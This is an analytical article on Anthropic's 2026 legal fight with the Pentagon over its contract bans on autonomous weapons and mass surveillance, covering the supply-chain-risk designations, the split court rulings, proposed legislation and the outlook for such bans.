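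A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and announced the supply-chain designation. He went further than Trump, declaring that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon, which buys its cloud services, and Anthropic, whose Claude it offers to other customers. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power, but he never withdrew the order.

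Agencies with no military role obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification only after the posts. On Monday 2 March, one business day later, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. The determination relied on two laws, so it amounted to two designations. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

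Meanwhile, Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language, wrote "I think we are very close here", and added that he was running out of time. Perhaps he thought a signed contract would remove the risk he had just described. Lin read the email less charitably, and thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing it.

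### The question about a military operation

Michael's memorandum described a risk that grew in stages. Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, and then became hostile in the press. Finally, its leadership questioned the military's use of Claude during active operations.

This last charge seems to refer to the question about the Maduro operation that reached the Pentagon through Palantir. In a sworn declaration, Michael attributed it to an unnamed Anthropic executive. The government's file doesn't show what the executive meant. The executive may have doubted that Claude could do the job, or that the operation was legal or moral. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon he did not object.

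The D.C. Circuit, apparently referring to the same episode, described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred using Claude in an ongoing operation. In the majority's view, the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". That account is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms.

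The majority also seems to treat two different risks as one. Anthropic can't make a deployed model stop working over a contract dispute, because it has no access to the model. The Pentagon's worry makes more sense for the next version of Claude, which Anthropic could train differently.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The company brought the rest of its case in federal court in San Francisco. The two laws define supply-chain risk in slightly different words.

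| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
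| To what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a national security system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Advance notice, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Outcome | Lin ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026 |

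Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government has generally used the label for companies it suspects of ties to adversary governments. Neither definition requires such ties, but an American supplier with a security clearance is much harder to describe as an "adversary" than as "any person".

### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

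On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product. But Anthropic had stated openly what it would not permit. She reasoned that if difficult or untrustworthy suppliers counted as adversaries, Congress's limits on the defense secretary's power would mean nothing.

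She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. To win this claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could defeat the claim by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private, and its lawyers argued that it would have.

Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology one day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust the company.

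The evidence is less one-sided than Lin suggests. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept his terms, but he did not ask it to stop talking to the press. This suggests that a company that refused privately might have received the same label. But a need for different contract terms doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why military contractors had to stop all other business with Anthropic. The case for retaliation is much stronger for those orders than for the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own systems.

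At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth wrote that none were reasonably available, without naming any he had considered.

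Anthropic had no chance to respond before the orders took effect. Lin thought this mattered because the Pentagon's main fear, that the company could disable Claude during an operation, was a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic under Section 4713, even though the company had protection under the other law.

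The court ruled on 25 September, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the majority opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joining it. As CCIA explains, the two judges read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word implies a bad motive, so what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that trains a model to refuse some of the government's requests can therefore be a supply-chain risk, even if it announces the restrictions in advance and has good reasons for them.

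Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The broad reading looks strange in context, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. In the majority's favor, however, Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items may not require malice.

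The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. "Promptly" is generous, since Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the notice on 4 March but the underlying determination only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

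Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at "nefarious actors" who use "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected to treating enforceable restrictions as a risk in themselves because a supplier that openly negotiates them doesn't fit that description.

The different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between the two courts. Lin also had more to review, including Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, which were the government's hardest actions to defend. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. But the courts also interpreted largely the same events differently. Lin concluded that the government had punished speech, while Katsas and Rao concluded that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract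 term.

### The case for the government

The best argument for the exclusion is that a commander could reasonably worry that the next version of Claude would fail to respond as needed at a critical moment, even if Anthropic isn't hostile and nobody there intends it. Nobody can fully predict what a language model will do. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic also trains its values into the model, and it had told the Pentagon that it objected to some lawful military uses.

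The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. It adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

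The government also had a practical reason for doing more than cancel a contract. Other companies had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from those products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors. But the rule she cited makes an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover the standard version of Claude.

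The weakness of this case is that most of it applies to every AI supplier, including OpenAI, which says it controls its own safeguards on classified systems. Pentagon officials evidently trusted OpenAI more, but they had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tampered with a model or planned to.

The government also gave the two courts different accounts of the danger, or at least let them reach different ones. In California, its lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract said. If that was the risk, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it, and there was little point in offering Anthropic a deal on 4 March. The D.C. Circuit instead upheld the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept those terms.

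Even someone who accepts the government's argument about risk may doubt that the government needed this law. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, but chose a rarely used statute and sought to stop the use of Claude immediately.

### Where the case stands in December

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says that Hegseth skipped the advance notice the statute requires, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

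The court had not decided by 20 November, and there was no public sign of a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts rarely rehear cases as a full court, but the split with the California court and Henderson's dissent make this case a better candidate than most.

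Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban, so a defense contractor can use Claude in commercial work unrelated to the Pentagon. An appeals court could overturn her ruling.

### What the refusal cost

The largest contract directly at stake was the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, though Anthropic may have lost much less than that. The company feared far larger losses from private customers. It told Lin's court that the full set of orders would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

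The government didn't rebut this estimate, but the estimate was a forecast by a company seeking an injunction. The injunction stopped most of the orders after about a month, and the documented damage from that month is smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations reported ended contracts and frozen partnerships but gave no total.

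The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude. By September, 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to its chief technology officer (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The migration therefore took longer than the 180 days the department had allowed itself. This suggests the break was also hard on the Pentagon, which had to replace a working system during a war with Iran.

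Anthropic could still lose business from companies that the D.C. Circuit did not order to stop using its products. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that sells to the Pentagon may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a military project.

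### What the refusal gained

None of this crippled Anthropic. The government cited reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing, and an increase in its valuation, as evidence that the orders had done no harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. That is a good legal answer, but the growth still shows that Anthropic could withstand the punishment for its refusal once the courts had limited it.

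It is much harder to tell whether the refusal caused any of the growth. Claude downloads surged during the dispute, which suggests some people approved of the refusal, but free downloads bring in little money by themselves, and business customers may have come for better models instead.

Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, and Catholic moral theologians. Many of them were defending the rights of government contractors or limits on executive power, and did not necessarily agree with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance.

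The most concrete gain from Anthropic's refusal may be OpenAI's March contract amendment on surveillance, which OpenAI added after a backlash in Anthropic's favor. If the amendment took effect, the refusal indirectly restricted the Pentagon more than Anthropic's own negotiations had.

### The government's use of Mythos

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the company announced Project Glasswing, a program that uses its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos.

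According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model, while NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's models.

Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Officials may have needed to understand a model that could find serious weaknesses in software, and they could study it without relying on it in combat. But letting the model examine sensitive systems still requires a good deal of trust in a suspected saboteur.

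Lin's ruling does not describe the terms on which agencies use Mythos, so it is unclear whether those terms include the two bans. Anthropic had little reason to drop them, because finding and fixing software vulnerabilities involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance. The bans would hardly matter for NASA, but they could matter a great deal for the NSA, which might want to use the same model to search Americans' records. The NSA's adoption of Mythos therefore doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned its position or that the government accepted it.

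Anthropic has not regained the Pentagon's other work through Mythos either. In October, six months after the White House meeting, Michael was still ruling out the company's return.

### Did the bans prevent anything?

Anthropic withheld its permission for the two uses, but that did not by itself prevent the Pentagon from pursuing them. In January 2026, a military unit would have broken Anthropic's terms if it had used Claude to profile a million Americans from purchased location records. The unit could now use Gemini instead if the Pentagon's lawyers approved the project, because Gemini's reported terms contain no binding ban.

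The Pentagon is therefore less restricted than it was before the dispute, even though Anthropic kept both bans. Accepting the clause would not have prevented that, because the same unit could then have used Claude. The refusal denied the military one company's models, and how much that matters depends on how much better those models are than the alternatives. Hegseth had called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but he was willing to replace it.

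## What would make the remaining bans last or lapse?

Anthropic kept both of its bans through a year in which the government punished it for refusing to drop them, while other developers gave up similar rules without being threatened. Whether the remaining bans last depends on how models improve and on what customers, employees and Congress do. Most of these factors affect the weapons ban differently from the surveillance ban.

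### What do past reversals suggest?

Among earlier bans, DeepSeek's on military use lasted about a month, OpenAI's lasted 11 months, and Meta's lasted 16 months before its first exception. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted almost seven years. That is four reversals in a combined 108 months, or one every 27 months. At that rate, a ban has about a 64% chance of surviving another year.

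This estimate counts only bans that ended. In May 2026, Amazon's terms still included its moratorium on police use of face comparison, after almost six years, and Anthropic's limits on military use are nearly three years old. Including those two gives one reversal every 53 months, or about an 80% chance that a ban survives another year.

Neither figure is very reliable, since adding two cases halved the rate. All four reversals also happened between January 2024 and February 2025, so they look more like one shift in the industry than four separate decisions, although DeepSeek, a Chinese company, presumably had its own reasons.

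The earlier bans were also easier to drop. OpenAI removed its ban in a revision whose changelog entry didn't mention the military. If Anthropic dropped one of its bans now, many people would see it as giving in to the Pentagon. The company could more easily keep the ban in its policy and grant an exception, as Meta did.

### Bans that depend on today's technology

Amodei's main public argument for the weapons ban is that current models aren't reliable enough, so the ban becomes harder to defend as models improve. His other concerns, about oversight and about who would command such weapons, could still apply if models became reliable, but he has put less weight on them when dealing with the Pentagon.

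OpenAI left itself room to change both of its bans. Its July principles base the list of uses it won't support on its "current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks, and safeguards", and say that how it carries out its commitments "may evolve" as these change. The list includes mass domestic surveillance, even though OpenAI objects to it because it can undermine democratic institutions, a problem that a more capable model would make worse.

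Some members of Congress have also tied limits on weapons to reliability. A bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Axios mentions no such condition for the bill's ban on mass surveillance. A bill by another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, would let the defense secretary waive its ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than a trained human operator.

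The result of Slotkin's test would depend on the conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests of Maven, the software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. A newer system might be more accurate than the analysts in clear weather but less accurate in snow, so whoever chooses the test conditions could largely decide when the ban ends. Under Slotkin's bill, the Pentagon would probably choose them, while Anthropic decides for its own ban.

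### How far have any-lawful-use terms spread?

The eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement agreed to "lawful operational use". In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the any-lawful-use standard. There is no sign that this has worked, but the deals make Claude easier to replace.

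In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military attack 2,000 targets in four days of the Iran war, according to Just Security. The Pentagon filed the statement in a lawsuit against xAI, so it may have had reason to stress how useful Grok was.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, tried to extend similar terms to the rest of the government. On 6 March, a week after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, it proposed a contract clause giving the government an "irrevocable" license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had objected to the same condition in its dispute with the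 Pentagon.

The clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms and applied even to developers that had no contract with the government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the supplier of its AI model complied with the clause, even though it uses the model under a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. If the model was Claude, the company would have had to either persuade Anthropic to change its terms or find another supplier.

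GSA's 17 June redraft pulled back from the sweeping license, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft would also require the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. It was only a proposal, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explained, so GSA could still change it. The outcome matters more for the surveillance ban than for the weapons ban, because civilian agencies don't fight wars, but some investigate Americans.

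It is unclear whether allied governments want the same terms. In July, OpenAI said it had set up cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and several EU institutions, but didn't publish the agreements. Cyber defense requires neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, so these governments had little reason to argue about either ban.

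A harder case would be an ally that wants to watch its own dissidents. OpenAI says its limits apply to every partner, but it may work with governments that don't "fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" if they are strategically important.

### Has pressure from employees or the public changed a contract?

OpenAI's March amendment, which followed a user boycott and employee protests, is the only clear case from 2026 of such pressure working, and only if the amendment took effect. The circumstances were unusually favorable. Customers could switch to Claude in minutes, and the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and had strong reason not to lose OpenAI as well.

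Google's employees had less success. Their April letter against classified work and the later resignations, including Turner's, had no visible effect on the contract. This may be partly because the letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition against Project Maven. Google's management could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and employees who wanted to leave in protest had fewer competitors to join.

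Pressure seems to work better when it comes with evidence of a specific abuse. Microsoft's employees had protested its work for the Israeli military for months, but the company withdrew services only after The Guardian reported what Unit 8200 was storing. Journalists will find it much harder to learn what the Pentagon does with a model on a classified network.

Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic and Google's Jeff Dean signed one, but both companies still made deals with the Pentagon. These supporters may have opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic without wanting the same restrictions in their own contracts.

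The public seems to sympathize with both bans. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the group's national poll, which found "overwhelming concerns" among voters about government surveillance with AI and about autonomous weapons without human oversight. The group campaigns for such limits, and people who tell a pollster they are worried may not act on it. The boycott of OpenAI is better evidence that some of them will act.

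### What has Congress proposed?

Congress could preserve a ban even if every developer dropped it. An any-lawful-use clause covers only legal uses, so if Congress outlawed a use, the clause would no longer permit it and nobody would have to renegotiate the contracts. Senate Democrats began drafting limits in March because of the dispute with Anthropic, as Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported. By mid-June they had introduced several bills:

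- **Coons and Reed** would regulate how the Pentagon buys, tests and uses autonomous weapons, and ban the use of military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States. They would exempt some weapons from review if the defense secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, a human supervised them continuously and Congress did not object.
- **Slotkin** would ban three uses of AI by the Pentagon: launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Her office said that US law already offers protections against mass surveillance and that the bill would make the ban explicit, according to MeriTalk.
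- **Adam Schiff** would require a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. One officer could therefore be responsible for a whole drone swarm.
- **Kirsten Gillibrand** would limit AI in nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but would exempt non-lethal, semi-autonomous and supposedly defensive systems, as Responsible Statecraft reported.
- **Mark Kelly** would require weapons to be designed so that commanders understand and control what they do.

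The Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, so Senator Chris Coons misdescribed the dispute when he accused the government of threatening companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). His office's summary of the bill, *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), makes a better case when it calls for "clear, statutory limits" on the domestic use of military AI.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons-Reed bill in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, according to the Arms Control Association, so the text has some support in both parties. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole defense bill to the full Senate.

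Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. A military unit that used any company's model to profile foreign students in Texas, or a million Americans from purchased location records, would apparently break this rule.

Just Security says the draft covers only "certain" surveillance activities, and the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the rival Democratic bills. It also applies only to the Defense Department, so the FBI and immigration agencies could still conduct the surveillance it restricts.

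The draft's weapons rules are less strict than Anthropic's. They would ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09, which doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons. Unlike Slotkin's bill, the draft would not let the defense secretary waive the ban.

But the draft also requires that commanders or operators be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, and it requires fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A drone that keeps choosing targets after it loses contact with its operators would have trouble meeting these requirements. The Pentagon could reply that a time limit set before launch is a way of terminating the attack.

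The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the reviews by rewriting the directive, which Trump ordered it to update in June. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested that an amendment by Kelly would go further and block the removal of humans from the "kill chain". That claim seems too strong, because a commander can satisfy the directive's standard by deciding to launch.

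The House version is weaker. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive with requirements on human responsibility, testing and intervention, but leaves most of the details to the department. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits.

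The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December, as Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything in the earlier drafts, so the June text is a poor guide to what becomes law. The Senate's limits will take effect only if the final version includes them, both chambers pass it, and the president signs it.

OpenAI said in July that it supported "legislative efforts" on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it didn't name a bill. Amodei has also called for Congress to act, but general support like this commits a developer to little. The Senate's standard for weapons is close to the one in OpenAI's own principles, so OpenAI could endorse it without changing those principles much. Endorsing the Senate's surveillance ban would be a bigger commitment, because OpenAI's principles rule out only "unauthorized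 or unconstrained" monitoring.

### What did the United States and China agree?

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

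Even if both governments mean what their leaders reportedly said, "involved" is a low standard, since a commander who sends a swarm into an area for an hour is involved in what it does. A detailed agreement that each side could verify would help the weapons ban last, because the most persuasive reason to drop the ban is the fear that China will field such weapons first. The leaders' statements do not cover what either government does to its own people.

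### Will the surveillance ban last?

The case for the surveillance ban gets stronger as models improve, because better models are better at finding dissidents. The ban also has political support. The Pentagon's only concession to public pressure concerned purchased data, and a Republican-led committee approved a ban on profiling people in the United States. The Pentagon has said repeatedly that it has no interest in mass surveillance, so it could accept a ban without admitting a loss.

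A ban can stay in a developer's contract after the government stops observing it. The Pentagon doesn't regard buying data as surveillance, and a developer that can't see its customer's requests won't know that the customer reads the ban differently. A major terrorist attack could also change what voters and lawyers are willing to accept, as the September 11 attacks did in 2001. The wording of Anthropic's ban will probably survive for years, but agencies could change how they interpret it much sooner, without announcing the change.

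### Will the weapons ban last?

The weapons ban seems likely to lapse first. Anthropic has already offered to help make fully autonomous weapons reliable. Once models pass a convincing reliability test, Anthropic would have to defend the ban with its less developed arguments about oversight while its competitors sold to the military. The Senate draft wouldn't do much to preserve the ban, because the ban would still be stricter than the law.

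Several things could delay the end of the ban on autonomous weapons. An enemy will try to fool a weapon in ways that a test can't fully anticipate, so good test scores may not show that the weapon is reliable. Current language models are also too large and slow to run inside a drone, which limits how much the military loses by respecting the ban. And the Pentagon has shut Anthropic out, so the company would gain little by dropping the ban unless the Pentagon made that a condition of letting it back in. A widely reported accident with an autonomous weapon would make the ban even harder to drop.

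Anthropic could weaken its ban on autonomous weapons without ever formally repealing it. It could start by allowing weapons that attack only ships or tanks, or that operate only under continuous supervision, and keep the ban on weapons that target people. That would follow from its argument about reliability, since a warship on the open sea is much easier to identify than a fighter in a crowded street.

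### What to watch for

Some of these events could happen within months, while others may take years.

| Event | Ban affected | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The new defense act includes the Senate's ban on using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States | Surveillance | The ban will last at the Pentagon, whichever company supplies the model |
| The government releases a signed OpenAI contract that includes the March amendment | Surveillance | Public pressure won a lasting limit |
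| GSA's final clause restores "any lawful Government purpose" | Mainly surveillance | Civilian agencies will press developers to drop their limits |
| OpenAI makes an agreement with the NSA and doesn't publish its limits | Surveillance | The ban may be weakening where it matters most |
| Anthropic publishes a reliability standard for autonomous weapons, or begins joint research on them with the Pentagon | Weapons | The company is preparing to lift or narrow the ban |
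| The Pentagon's new version of Directive 3000.09 drops the senior review or the human judgment standard | Weapons | Limits that refer to Pentagon policy, such as OpenAI's, will weaken |
| The United States and China publish a text that defines human control and lets each side check compliance | Weapons | There is less pressure to field autonomous weapons first |
| Anthropic returns to the Pentagon's list of suppliers without publishing its terms | Both | The company may have accepted exceptions |
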